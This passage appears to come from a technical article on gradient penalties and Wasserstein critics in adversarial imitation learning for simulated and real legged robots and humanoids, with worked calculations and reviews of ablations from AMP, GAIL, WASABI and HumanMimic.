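In the one-parameter GAN, the slope is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter where the penalty measures it. It does matter for a neural network, which can be flat in one place and steep in another.

Suppose a reference transition and a policy transition are 0.5 apart in feature space, and the discriminator scores them +1 and −1. If the score changes linearly between them, its slope has magnitude 2/0.5 = 4. The classification loss is zero, but AMP's gradient penalty is 5 · 4² = 80. A discriminator that outputs 0 everywhere has no penalty and a classification loss of only (0 − 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 2.

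With w = 10, training would therefore flatten the straight line almost completely. If the line has slope m and crosses zero halfway between the two transitions, their scores are ±m/4 and the total loss is 2(m/4 − 1)² + 5m². The loss is lowest at m ≈ 0.098, which gives scores of +0.024 and −0.024. The corresponding rewards under AMP's formula are 0.76 and 0.74.

A network can avoid this cost with two units that are inactive at the reference transition. Let x be the distance from that transition, and let

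f(x) = 1 − 10 · max(0, x − 0.1) + 10 · max(0, x − 0.3).

The score stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.1, drops to −1 between 0.1 and 0.3, and stays there.

| Score | Steepest slope | Classification loss | AMP's penalty | Same penalty averaged along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plateau and cliff | 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The cliff has the lowest possible total loss under AMP's objective, even though it is the steepest of the three. R2 wouldn't change this, because the score is also flat at the policy transition. The perfect discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou constructed has the same shape, with zero slope around every data point, so a zero-centred penalty at the samples cannot rule it out.

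A penalty along the path can detect the cliff. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that the slopes along a path must add up to the total change in score. A drop of 2 over a distance of 0.5 therefore means an average slope of 4, whatever the shape. Because the penalty squares the slope, it is smallest when the score falls in a straight line and larger when it falls off a cliff.

In practice, R1 probably smooths more than its formula requires. A network's weights affect its score at many inputs at once, so flattening the score at the reference transitions also tends to flatten it nearby. The loss allows a cliff, but gradient descent may not find one. However, when Huang and colleagues trained an image GAN with R1 alone, the slope at generated samples exploded and training diverged. Adding R2 made training stable. R2 helps because it penalizes the slope at the generator's current samples, including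 any that have just reached a cliff.

The WGAN-GP penalty is applied at points sampled on paths between real and generated data. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) notes that it constrains the gradient only at those points, leaving much of the data region unchecked. With motion data, many of the sampled points also aren't possible poses. For example, the midpoint between two rotations in AMP's six-number encoding usually isn't a valid rotation.

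### Can a policy overshoot without a gradient?

Peng and colleagues justify the penalty by citing an instability that Mescheder and colleagues described. If the discriminator has a nonzero gradient at the reference data, the generator can overshoot, leave the data and start to oscillate. Taken literally, this explanation doesn't fit AMP, because its policy receives only reward values rather than gradients from the discriminator.

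Rewards can still produce the same overshoot. Suppose the clips show walking at 1.2 m/s and the policy has been too slow. The discriminator may have learned that faster is better, so it may score 1.3 m/s above 1.2 m/s. The policy tries both speeds, gets a higher reward at 1.3 m/s and accelerates past the speed in the clips. The discriminator then learns to reject the higher speed, and the policy slows down again.

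In the one-parameter GAN, let the policy output x = θ + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the reward be ψx. The policy gradient is the average of (δ/σ²) · ψ(θ + δ). The θ term averages to zero and the δ term to ψσ²/σ² = ψ, so on average the policy gets the same update as a generator with direct access to the reward's gradient. If the reward is curved, the average update equals the reward's slope averaged over the noise. A flat spot at the reference motion therefore helps only if it is wide enough to cover most of the noise.

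AMP's reward function and PPO's advantage normalization both weaken the link to the eigenvalues above. The slope of AMP's reward is ½(1 − f) times the slope of the score f. While the reference transitions still score close to 1, this factor is close to zero, so the reward levels off there even without a penalty. The factor rises to about ½ late in training if the policy becomes good enough to bring the scores near 0. Because PPO normalizes advantages, a smaller reward slope doesn't shrink the policy's updates proportionally. Overshooting may therefore explain the penalty's benefit near the end of training, but it can't explain a benefit at the start, when the policy is far from the clips.

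### Similar rewards for similar motions

The other explanation is that the penalty makes the reward smooth. A reward r has Lipschitz constant K if

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for any two transitions x and y. With a small K, two strides that differ by a millimetre of foot placement earn nearly the same reward, so the policy update contains less noise. A small K also rules out cliffs. If the score differs between the clips and the policy's motion, it has to change gradually in between, and a slightly better attempt can earn slightly more.

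AMP's reward formula preserves this smoothness. Its derivative with respect to the score f is ½(1 − f), which is at most 1 in magnitude wherever the reward is above zero, so the reward is never steeper than the score. GAIL's −log(1 − D) also preserves smoothness if the penalty applies to the logit. If the penalty applies to the probability D instead, it can be small even where the logit is steep, because the sigmoid saturates. At a logit of −8, the slope of D is about 3,000 times smaller than that of the logit, and the penalty almost vanishes because it squares the slope of D.

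Smooth rewards also help the value function. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that sharp peaks in the reward cause sharp peaks in the value estimates, which then mislead the policy. A simplified calculation shows the connection. Suppose two rollouts start a distance d apart, and the gap between them grows by at most a factor c per step. With discount factor γ, their values differ by at most

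K · d · (1 + γc + (γc)² + …) = K · d / (1 − γc), if γc < 1.

For γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the limit is 100 · K · d, so halving the Lipschitz constant halves the limit. At c = 1.02, the sum has no limit. Legged movement often amplifies small differences much faster than that, for instance when a foot either clears the edge of a step or catches on it. A smooth reward therefore can't guarantee smooth values, though it removes one source of roughness. AMP probably benefits less from this than the systems Blondé and colleagues studied, because it estimates values and advantages from rewards over many steps, which reduces the effect of a spike in a single reward.

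The penalty also resembles adding noise to the clips, a known remedy for perfect separation. Near a reference transition, treat the score as a straight line and add Gaussian noise δ of variance σ² to every feature. The average loss becomes

E[(f(φ + δ) − 1)²] = (f(φ) − 1)² + σ²‖∇f(φ)‖².

With w = 10, the extra term matches AMP's penalty when σ² = w/2 = 5. For features with a variance of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation about 2.2 times that of the features, which is far too large for the linear approximation to hold. But the comparison gives a sense of how strong a penalty with w = 10 can be.

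Smoothness is the more convincing explanation for AMP because it depends only on reward values and can help from the first round. However, R1 doesn't enforce a Lipschitz constant away from the reference transitions, so this explanation requires the penalty to make the discriminator smoother there too. Measuring the discriminator's slope at policy transitions and at points between the policy and reference transitions, with and without the penalty, would show how far the smoothness extends.

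Too much smoothness is also harmful. If the penalty flattens the score to 0 everywhere, every transition earns 0.75, including those of a character that stands still. The policy then has the same problem as under saturation, and it also has a strong incentive to avoid falling.

### Why the weight depends on the inputs

The effect of a penalty weight of w = 10 depends on the units of the features, because the slope does. If a hand position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the same movement produces a number 100 times larger, so the slope is 100 times smaller and the squared slope is 10,000 times smaller. The weight would have to rise from 10 to 100,000 to penalize the same scoring function equally.

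Raw units also influence which features the discriminator uses. Suppose a hand position typically varies by 0.1 m and a joint velocity by 5 radians per second. To change the score by 1 over a feature's typical range, the discriminator needs a slope of 10 on the position but only 0.2 on the velocity. AMP's penalty is 500 for the position slope and 0.2 for the velocity slope, so training favours the velocity even if the position is more informative about style. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this bias, but it can create another if a feature hardly varies in the clips. Dividing by a tiny number turns a small deviation by the policy into a large distance, so the discriminator can separate the policy's motion from the clips with a small slope and little penalty. If the standard deviations are updated during training, the effective strength of the penalty changes with them.

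Longer windows also weaken the penalty. If two gaits differ by d in each of H frames, the distance between the windows is d√H. Separating their scores by 2 requires a slope of at least 2/(d√H), whose square is 4/(d²H). Increasing the window from two frames to eight therefore cuts the penalty for the same separation to a quarter, and w would have to rise from 10 to 40 to compensate. If the difference is confined to a single frame, as with a glitch, the penalty is the same for both window lengths.

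The penalty is also larger when the discriminator has to compute velocities from poses. At 30 frames per second, a joint's velocity is roughly 30(q₂ − q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are its angles in two consecutive frames. Suppose the score changes by b per unit of velocity. If velocity is an input, the squared slope is b². If the network has to compute velocity from the two angles, the slopes are 30b and −30b, and their squares add up to 1,800b². This calculation assumes unscaled features, but the penalty may have discouraged AMP's discriminator from computing joint velocities, which could explain why the rolling character got stuck when they weren't provided as inputs.

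## What experiments show about the gradient penalty

Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate single clips with no task reward, and compared the full AMP system with a version without the gradient penalty and a version without velocity features in the discriminator's inputs. The penalty was the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, the characters learned many skills substantially more slowly, and the final motions had visible artifacts.

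Peng and colleagues tracked time-warped pose error during training but published the ablation only as learning curves, without final errors. The artifacts were judged by eye from the accompanying video. The main single-clip comparison used three random seeds per motion, but the paper doesn't say how many the ablation used. The ablation shows that the penalty helped, but not how much it lowered the final error. They also tested only one setting, a coefficient of 10 at reference transitions, so a different coefficient or applying the penalty elsewhere might have worked better.

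The slower learning suggests that the penalty helps by smoothing the reward as well as by preventing overshooting near the clips. Peng and colleagues don't report the discriminator's scores, so their ablation can't confirm that the unpenalized discriminator saturated.

An ablation by Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, provides some of that missing evidence. They trained simulated characters with several discriminators at once. When they removed the gradient penalty, the discriminators could easily identify the character's motion, as one would expect if they were approaching saturation. The comparison was based on 20 trials.

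### Off-policy and on-policy imitation

A year before AMP, Blondé and colleagues had made a stronger claim about GAIL. They argued that limiting the slope of the reward is necessary when the algorithm is off-policy, meaning that the policy and value function learn from stored past experience. They tested this on six simulated bodies, from a double pendulum with one motor to a humanoid with 17. The demonstrations came from a trained agent with the same body. Each experiment used five base seeds and at most ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 transitions.

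Without regularization, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization, which rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how far each layer can stretch its input, helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the label 1 on demonstrations with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the demonstrator. With a gradient penalty, they came close to the demonstrator's score. The difference was large on every body except the pendulum, and adding label smoothing to the gradient penalty helped very little.

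The penalty was the one-centred kind from WGAN-GP, and a one-sided version gave similar results. It therefore seems enough to keep the discriminator's slope below some limit, without holding it at exactly 1.

Blondé and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty in on-policy GAIL, where the policy trains on fresh rollouts, as it does in AMP. The agents reached top performance without the penalty, and the four-legged "ant" and two-legged "cheetah" reached it sooner that way. The penalty sped up learning on the hopper and the walker, and helped most on the humanoid.

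The word "necessary" therefore applies only to off-policy learning in their setup, which used 16 parallel workers and 12 or 48 hours of training. The much larger study by Orsini and colleagues later found that ordinary regularizers such as weight decay and dropout often perform as well as the gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues reply that these regularizers also indirectly limit the discriminator's slope.

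On-policy GAIL could work without the penalty but AMP could not, even though AMP also trains its policy on fresh rollouts. One likely reason is that GAIL's demonstrations came from the same simulated body, so they contained no retargeting errors for a discriminator to detect. Another is that Blondé and colleagues scored agents by the task's own reward, which a jerky gait can still earn, whereas Peng and colleagues measured the distance to the clip and looked at the motion. The penalty helped on-policy GAIL most on the humanoid, the body most like AMP's characters.

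### The bound on the value function

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to bootstrapping, in which the value function learns from targets that contain its own later estimates, so it does little to average out peaks in the reward. They support this with a bound on the slope of the value function. Suppose that the simulator and the policy are deterministic and that the reward has Lipschitz constant δ. Let A be the largest slope of the next state with respect to the current state and action, let B be the largest slope of the action with respect to the state, and let C = A² · max(1, B²). Their result for an endless episode is

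‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ / √(1 − γ²C), if γ²C < 1.

The published bound is too small. For example, if a body's state never changes, the reward in state s is δs, and the policy always chooses the same action, then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, so at γ = 0.99 the formula allows a slope of at most 7.1δ. But the value is δs · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100δs, which has a slope of 100δ. The proof replaces the squared length of a sum of gradients with the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the gradients point the same way. If √C limits how much a small difference can grow in one step, adding the lengths instead gives a bound of δ / (1 − γ√C), which has the same form as the limit worked out earlier and equals 100δ in this example. The qualitative conclusion still holds, and it still requires that small differences grow slowly.

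Blondé and colleagues also report that agents imitated better when the discriminator met the slope limit consistently during training, and they call this a strong predictor of performance. The causation could partly run the other way, because the ideal discriminator becomes flatter as a policy approaches the demonstrations, which makes the limit easier to meet.

### Moving the penalty to the policy's motion

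The most informative test of where to apply the penalty comes from a method related to AMP. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator for motion tracking, where the character has to match a particular pose at each moment. The discriminator's input is the target pose's features minus the character's. Perfect tracking gives a vector of zeros, so the zero vector is the only positive example, and every error the character makes is a negative example. The loss is cross-entropy and the reward is −log(1 − D), as in GAIL.

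When the only positive example is zero, a discriminator can separate the data trivially by outputting 1 there and 0 everywhere else. AMP's penalty would limit the slope only at zero, so the output could still drop sharply right beside it. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the slope at the policy's errors instead.

They compared five versions on several motions:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
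| None | Much higher tracking error, often no effective policy |
| WGAN-GP (slope of 1, between positive and negative examples) | Much higher tracking error |
| Positive example only | Better than the two above, but less accurate and slower than the two below |
| Negative examples only | Low tracking error |
| Both | Low tracking error, slightly faster learning |

Penalizing the slope at the single positive example still helped a good deal, which supports the earlier suggestion that flattening the score at one point also flattens it nearby. But it helped less than penalizing the slope where the policy's errors were.

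The poor result for WGAN-GP is harder to interpret, because this version differs from the successful ones in both its target slope and where it is applied. Testing a zero-centred penalty between the examples would have separated the two effects. Zhang and colleagues also don't report retuning the coefficient for each version. Blondé and colleagues had good results with a target of 1, so that target isn't a bad choice for every discriminator.

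The experiment makes a penalty at policy transitions worth trying in AMP, particularly with a very short clip. It doesn't prove that the penalty would help, because even AMP's shortest clip has about 13 positive examples, spread over a whole movement, and AMP's discriminator scores motion without a target pose. *Push the Limit*, the method for sprinting humanoids, penalizes the slope on both datasets, but it also uses a Wasserstein loss.

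### A possible cost of smoothness

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty also caused one of their method's failures. On a running clip, the average position error was 0.165 m, compared with 0.013 m for *DeepMimic*, a tracking method with a hand-designed reward. The character's joints moved correctly, with a lower velocity error than *DeepMimic*'s (0.478 against 0.584 radians per second), but the character was in the wrong place. The root position takes up only three numbers in a long vector, and Zhang and colleagues think the penalty stopped the discriminator from giving those three enough weight.

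A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the vector has 300 numbers. An error of 0.1 in each of them puts the vector 1.73 from zero, while the same error in only three puts it 0.17 from zero. To lower the score by 1 over that distance, the discriminator needs a slope of 0.58 in the first case and 5.8 in the second, so the squared slope is 100 times larger in the second. The penalty therefore makes it easier for the discriminator to penalise errors that appear in many features at once.

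The penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. With the same coefficient, their method matched *DeepMimic* on walking (0.009 m for both) and nearly matched it on jogging (0.024 m against 0.021 m). Training on the running clip with a smaller coefficient would have tested the penalty's effect directly.

In another experiment, where the character had to follow steering commands while tracking a clip, they avoided the problem by multiplying the errors in speed and direction by 50 before adding them to the vector. This makes the penalty for responding to a given error 2,500 times smaller. In the walking version of this task, the velocity error was 0.274 m/s, compared with 0.374 for AMP and 0.411 for *DeepMimic*. They don't report a run without the factor of 50.

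### Does the penalty prevent exploitation?

These results all concern stability, learning speed or accuracy, and none of the experiments tested whether the penalty prevents the policy from exploiting the discriminator. Testing this would involve training policies with and without the penalty, then comparing their style reward with an independent measure such as pose error. Higher pose error alone, as in AMP's ablation, could come from exploitation or from failed learning.

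There is some evidence that the policy can exploit the discriminator even with the penalty in place. The AMP character that held a fixed pose on the floor instead of rolling came from the ablation that removed velocity features but kept the penalty, so the penalty didn't make up for the missing features.

Xu and Karamouzas also found that, with one choice of joint features as input, the policy could fool the discriminators. Including velocity terms pushed the discriminators towards saturation. They distinguished the character's motion from the clip so easily that its rewards were very low, even when its poses looked similar. In AMP, though, velocity features helped the character to roll.

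Even with the penalty, the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained sometimes learned safe behaviour instead of the intended motion. One stood on the ground instead of performing a side flip, and another lay down and got up again instead of rolling. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the early termination that other tracking methods use. They didn't check whether a completed flip would have earned more reward, so the cause may be poor exploration rather than a fault in the reward.

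The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments by Blondé and colleagues. They used GAIL's always-positive reward, which can favour survival over imitation. With the gradient penalty, agents still scored close to the demonstrators, even without special treatment of the end of an episode. The same tasks did let agents collect reward by surviving instead of imitating. Agents trained on a different reward, fixed in advance and without the penalty, stayed alive until time ran out and never improved further. But the two rewards differed in much more than the penalty. The demonstrators also never fell, so on these tasks a bias towards survival pushed agents towards imitating them.

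### Coefficients in use

Published gradient penalty coefficients aren't directly comparable because only some formulas include AMP's factor of ½. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, so the coefficient of 5 in their AMP baseline gives the same penalty as AMP's coefficient of 10.

| System | Coefficient | Weight on the average squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| AMP, Peng and colleagues | 10 | 5 |
| WASABI | 5 | 5, or 2.5 if halved |
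| AMP baseline of Diwan and colleagues | 5 | 5, or 2.5 if halved |
| skrl default | 5 | 5, or 2.5 if halved |
| AMP baseline of Zhang and colleagues, humanoid | 5 | 5 |
| The same baseline, EVAL robot | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Differential discriminator, humanoid | 1 (0.1 for climbing) | 1 (0.1) |
| Differential discriminator, EVAL robot | 1 | 1 |
| Differential discriminator, Go1 quadruped | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Differential discriminator, planar walker | 0.001 | 0.001 |

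The classification loss matters too. Code that averages its two terms instead of adding them doubles the relative strength of the penalty.

A gradient penalty coefficient chosen for one robot may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train two AMP baselines, one for a humanoid and one for EVAL, a small Sony robot, but the coefficients differ by a factor of 50, and the paper doesn't explain why. The scale of the inputs could account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues normalize the difference vector before the discriminator receives it, while Peng and colleagues describe no rescaling of AMP's features. The AMP paper's coefficient of 10 is therefore only a rough guide for a system with standardized inputs.

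### Tuning the coefficient

The right coefficient depends on the input scaling, so it makes sense to settle the scaling first. With standardized features and AMP's least-squares loss, a weight of 5 on the average squared slope is a reasonable start. The coefficients in the table span more than three orders of magnitude, so the first sweep should move in factors of ten (such as 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 50), with several seeds for each value, before any finer tuning.

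If the penalty is too weak, pose error tends to swing from one checkpoint to the next, as it did in AMP without the penalty. An excessive policy learning rate can cause the same swings, and rescoring a fixed batch of transitions helps distinguish the two causes. The other sign of a weak penalty is the saturation that Li and colleagues describe.

A higher penalty coefficient won't necessarily fix saturation. If the discriminator's slope is small at the reference transitions but very large at the policy's transitions or between the two, its output probably changes abruptly where AMP's penalty doesn't apply. Adding a penalty at the policy's transitions is then a better next step than multiplying the existing coefficient by ten.

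When the penalty is too strong, the discriminator gives nearly the same score to everything. AMP's classification loss then stays close to 2 and the style reward close to 0.75. With cross-entropy, the corresponding loss is 1.39, or 0.69 if the code averages the two terms. These values can also occur when the policy matches the clips perfectly. To distinguish the two cases, one can score a fixed set of motions: a held-out clip, the same clip with added jitter, a character standing still and a character falling over. A useful discriminator still scores the unaltered clip clearly above the other three.

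The style reward is a poor guide to the best penalty coefficient, because a stronger penalty can raise the reward without changing the motion, as in the earlier example with two transitions 0.5 apart. Pose error, or another measure that doesn't depend on the discriminator, allows a fair comparison between coefficients.

The style reward can fall while the policy improves. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023), which trains a legged robot with both a tracking reward and an adversarial style reward, recorded a rapid fall in the style reward over the first 1,000 rounds, while the robot's joint tracking improved quickly. The discriminator was probably learning faster than the policy at that stage.

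That system combined AMP's penalty with gradient clipping, which is easily confused with the penalty. Clipping limits each update to the discriminator's weights, here to a norm of 0.5. It stops a single bad batch from changing the network too much, but many small updates can still make the score steep. The developers found training relatively stable, but they also credit the tracking reward and a value function that received a code for the current motion, so their result doesn't show what clipping contributed.

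## Using a Wasserstein critic

Even with a gradient penalty, AMP's discriminator is still a classifier. Its least-squares loss is lowest when the clips score 1 and the policy's motion scores −1, however far apart the two kinds of motion are. Training a Wasserstein critic raises its mean score on the clips and lowers its mean score on the policy's motion as far as a limit on its slope allows, without target scores. The gap between the means therefore grows with the distance between the datasets. In principle, a robot that is nowhere near a backflip can still get a higher reward for a slightly better attempt.

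### The distance and its dual form

The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed training GANs to reduce it. For the reference distribution P_ref and the policy's distribution P_pol, it is

W(P_ref, P_pol) = min over γ of E[‖x − y‖],

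where the plan γ pairs reference transitions x with policy transitions y in proportions that match both distributions. Suppose the clips contain steps at 1.0 and 2.0 m/s, and the policy takes steps at 0.8 and 1.4 m/s, all equally often. Pairing 1.0 with 0.8 and 2.0 with 1.4 gives an average distance of 0.4. The other pairing gives 0.8, so W is 0.4.

Searching over all pairings is impractical for large sets of motion data. A classical duality theorem gives the same number as a maximum over functions:

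W(P_ref, P_pol) = max over f of E_ref[f(x)] − E_pol[f(y)], where f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

In the example, f(x) = x averages 1.5 on the clips and 1.1 on the policy's steps, so the difference is again 0.4. A Wasserstein critic is a neural network trained to approximate the best f by minimizing the loss E_pol[f] − E_ref[f], with some method of limiting its slope. If the limit is K instead of 1, the maximum of E_ref[f] − E_pol[f] is K times W.

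### Why the slope limit matters

Suppose all the reference data lies at one point and all the policy's motion lies at another, a distance d away. The Wasserstein distance is d, so it falls steadily to zero as the points approach each other, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until they coincide. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same comparison with two parallel lines.

AMP's policy learns from differences in how the critic scores its attempts. Suppose one attempt is 5 units from the reference and another is 4 units away in the same direction. The best Wasserstein critic scores each attempt as its negative distance from the reference, so they score −5 and −4, and the closer attempt earns 1 more. An ideal least-squares discriminator scores both attempts −1, which AMP's formula converts to zero reward.

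A slope limit would also help a least-squares discriminator, but only near the clips. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it can fall from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2. Once every attempt is further than that from the clips, the discriminator can score every clip 1 and every attempt −1, which brings its loss to zero. The Wasserstein critic's loss has no such fixed minimum, so its score can keep falling as attempts get further from the clips.

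Without a slope limit, the critic loses this advantage. The function f(x) = −kx has a gap of kd, which training can increase without limit by raising k, so the gap no longer measures distance. A function that drops sharply to −1,000 just beside the reference and then stays flat also has a large gap, but it gives the same score to attempts 4 and 5 units away.

The limit also reduces the influence of trivial differences. In the earlier example of perfect separation, an elbow was bent one degree too far in every clip. A classifier can spread its full range of scores across that one degree (0.017 radians), while a critic with a slope of at most 1 can create a score difference of at most 0.017. A fallen body can still score far lower because it differs in many features. This protection depends on how the features are scaled, because the critic measures distance between feature vectors, not quality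 of movement.

Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that more training makes a critic more useful, whereas it makes an ordinary discriminator saturate. When they trained both to convergence on two separated bell curves, the discriminator's output went flat and the critic's became a nearly straight line. They limited the critic's slope by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to limit it.

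Gulrajani and colleagues found that critics with clipped weights learned functions that were far too simple, and that weight decay caused similar problems. They replaced clipping with their one-centred penalty. Few motion systems use this penalty unchanged, so it is worth checking what limits the critic's slope in each one.

### WASABI: a robot carried through a backflip

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica et al., 2022) gives the first detailed comparison of the two losses for legged robots. Its method, WASABI, trained Solo 8, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to leap forwards, move in a wave, stand up on its hind legs and do a backflip. A person demonstrated each motion 20 times by carrying the unpowered robot through it by hand. Motion capture recorded only the velocity, rotation rate and height of the robot's body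 and the direction of gravity, for a total of ten numbers per frame.

These recordings are very hard to imitate. The robot may be physically unable to reproduce them. They also contain no joint angles, so episodes cannot start in the middle of a flip, and an untrained policy begins far from the clips and stays there. There is no task reward for flipping. Apart from the imitation reward, the policy gets only small penalties for things like high torque and jerky actions, and a large one when the robot's body hits the ground.

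A Wasserstein critic's scores have no fixed scale, so Li and colleagues normalize them. They keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and use

r = (f − μ) / σ

as the imitation reward. Doubling every score, or adding 100 to all of them, then makes no difference once the running statistics have caught up.

Normalization makes the average reward about zero, so a policy that is worse than average collects negative rewards and could gain by crashing early. To prevent this, the robot receives a termination penalty of −5σ/(1 − γ) if its body hits the ground, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and γ is the discount factor. The penalty equals the discounted return from a reward of −5σ on every step forever. After normalization σ is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty is −500.

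They justify the figure by saying that a reward with zero mean and unit variance stays above −5 with a probability of more than 99.99%. That is true if the rewards are normally distributed, but under another distribution with the same mean and variance, up to 1 in 26 could fall below −5. In practice, the penalty is still so large that crashing is almost never worthwhile.

The penalty for crashing may also discourage risky attempts. Suppose standing earns the average reward of zero, and a successful flip leads to a motion that earns 1 more per step, for a total of 100. Since a crash reduces the return by 500, attempting the flip has a higher expected return than standing only if the chance of crashing is below one in six.

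The critic nevertheless learned a reward that produced backflips. Li and colleagues compared it with a least-squares version of AMP, adapted to learn without a task reward, using five random seeds. The table gives the time-warped distance between the robot's body motion and the demonstrations, and the same distance for a robot that stands still. Lower is better, and distances are comparable only within a row.

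| Motion | Wasserstein | Least squares | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 ± 16 | 155 ± 18 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 ± 12 | 231 ± 6 | 460 |
| Stand-up | 351 ± 89 | 678 ± 7 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 ± 57 | 814 ± 20 | 878 |

Both methods work on the leap and the wave, and neither is clearly better. Only the Wasserstein critic succeeds on the two harder motions, the backflip and the stand-up. On the backflip, the least-squares policy barely improves on standing still, and on the stand-up it ends up further from the demonstrations than a motionless robot.

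Some of the learned policies also worked on the real Solo 8. The backflip had a distance of 504, close to the 477 in simulation, but the stand-up failed because the robot lost its balance after rising. A simulated ANYmal, a much larger four-legged robot, learned the wave and the backflip from the same demonstrations, with 0.25 m added to the recorded height.

### How much of WASABI's advantage comes from the loss?

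The two methods differed in more than the loss. Li and colleagues tuned each one separately for each task, which is fair as a contest but makes the cause of the difference harder to isolate. These were the settings for the backflip:

| Setting | Wasserstein | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in each transition | 16 | 2 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| Discriminator learning rate | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
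| Discriminator optimizer | RMSprop | SGD |
| Weight of the imitation reward | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The window length is the most obvious possible explanation. At 50 steps per second, 16 frames cover about a third of a second, or roughly a quarter of a recorded flip, while two frames show only an instant of it. A policy that repeats one easy moment of the flip would be harder to detect from two frames.

A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Li and colleagues trained expert policies with hand-written rewards, used 1,000 simulated trajectories from each as demonstrations, and scored the imitators with the same rewards. This time, least squares had the longer window, eight frames against two. It still did worse:

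| Task and discriminator inputs | Wasserstein | Least squares | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-up, body only | 1.54 | 1.07 | 2.24 |
| Stand-up, body and joints | 1.68 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Backflip, body only | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Backflip, body and joints | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Higher is better here. For the stand-up with body data only, the difference is about one standard deviation across five seeds, so it could be due to chance. The other three differences are much larger. The paper describes the Wasserstein policies as comparable to the experts. This overstates the backflip result, where they earned less than half the expert's reward.

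Adding the joints to the discriminator's input cut the least-squares stand-up score from 1.07 to 0.44, even though they described the expert's motion more completely. This fits the saturation explanation, since every extra input gives the discriminator another way to tell the datasets apart.

WASABI may not approximate a Wasserstein distance. It uses AMP's zero-centred gradient penalty, which pushes the critic's slope toward 0 only on reference transitions, where an optimal Wasserstein critic would usually have a slope of 1. Elsewhere, weight decay is the only explicit limit on the slope.

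Weight decay alone cannot stop the critic from growing without limit. WASABI's critic has three layers of weights with ReLU units between them, so multiplying all its weights by s and suitably scaling its biases multiplies its score by about s³. This can lower the Wasserstein loss by an amount that grows as s³, while the weight decay penalty grows only as s², so beyond some size, larger weights always lower the sum of the two. The gradient penalty grows as s⁶ and would stop this growth, but only if the critic has some slope at the reference transitions. A critic that is flat there and steep elsewhere can still grow without limit.

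The very low learning rate may have been the effective limit on how steep WASABI's critic could become. RMSprop rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. With 80 updates per round over 5,000 rounds, a weight can move by only about 0.04 in total at a rate of 0.0000001, which is about the size of a typical initial weight in a layer with 512 inputs.

Normalization could also explain part of the advantage. AMP's formula gives zero reward to every score below −1, while WASABI's normalized reward keeps the differences between those scores and scales them up. Li and colleagues plotted both rewards for the backflip around the demonstrated heights and pitch rates. The least-squares reward was nearly uniform, while the Wasserstein reward clearly traced the demonstrations. They don't report a test of a least-squares discriminator with the same normalized,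 unclipped reward, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the reward formula.

### HumanMimic: bounding the scores

WASABI learned without a task reward, but Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023), in *HumanMimic*, had to balance the critic's reward against a task reward. They trained JAXON, a full-sized humanoid with 31 controlled joints, in simulation to follow speed commands from 0 to 5 m/s. The reference data consisted of 42.6 seconds of standing, squat walking, normal walking and running.

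Their style reward is e^f, where f is the critic's score. With an ordinary Wasserstein loss, the score for the policy's motion fell to large negative values early in training. At a score of −10, the reward is about 0.00005, so the policy received almost no style reward and failed to learn natural motion.

One problem is that a plain critic's scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the Wasserstein loss unchanged but multiplies e^f by about 22,000. WASABI's normalization removes this offset, which may be why an unbounded critic worked in that work.

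Tang and colleagues instead put the score through a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1:

L = −E_ref[tanh(ηf)] + E_pol[tanh(ηf)] + λ · E[max(0, ‖∇f‖ − 1)²].

The last term of the loss is a one-sided gradient penalty at points between the two datasets. The recommended value of η is between 0.1 and 0.5. At η = 0.3, the loss is about a hundred times less sensitive to a change in the score at −10 than at 0, so training soon stops pushing the score down. The bound also determines where zero lies on the score's scale. In the example with two points, the loss is lowest when their scores are equally far above and below zero.

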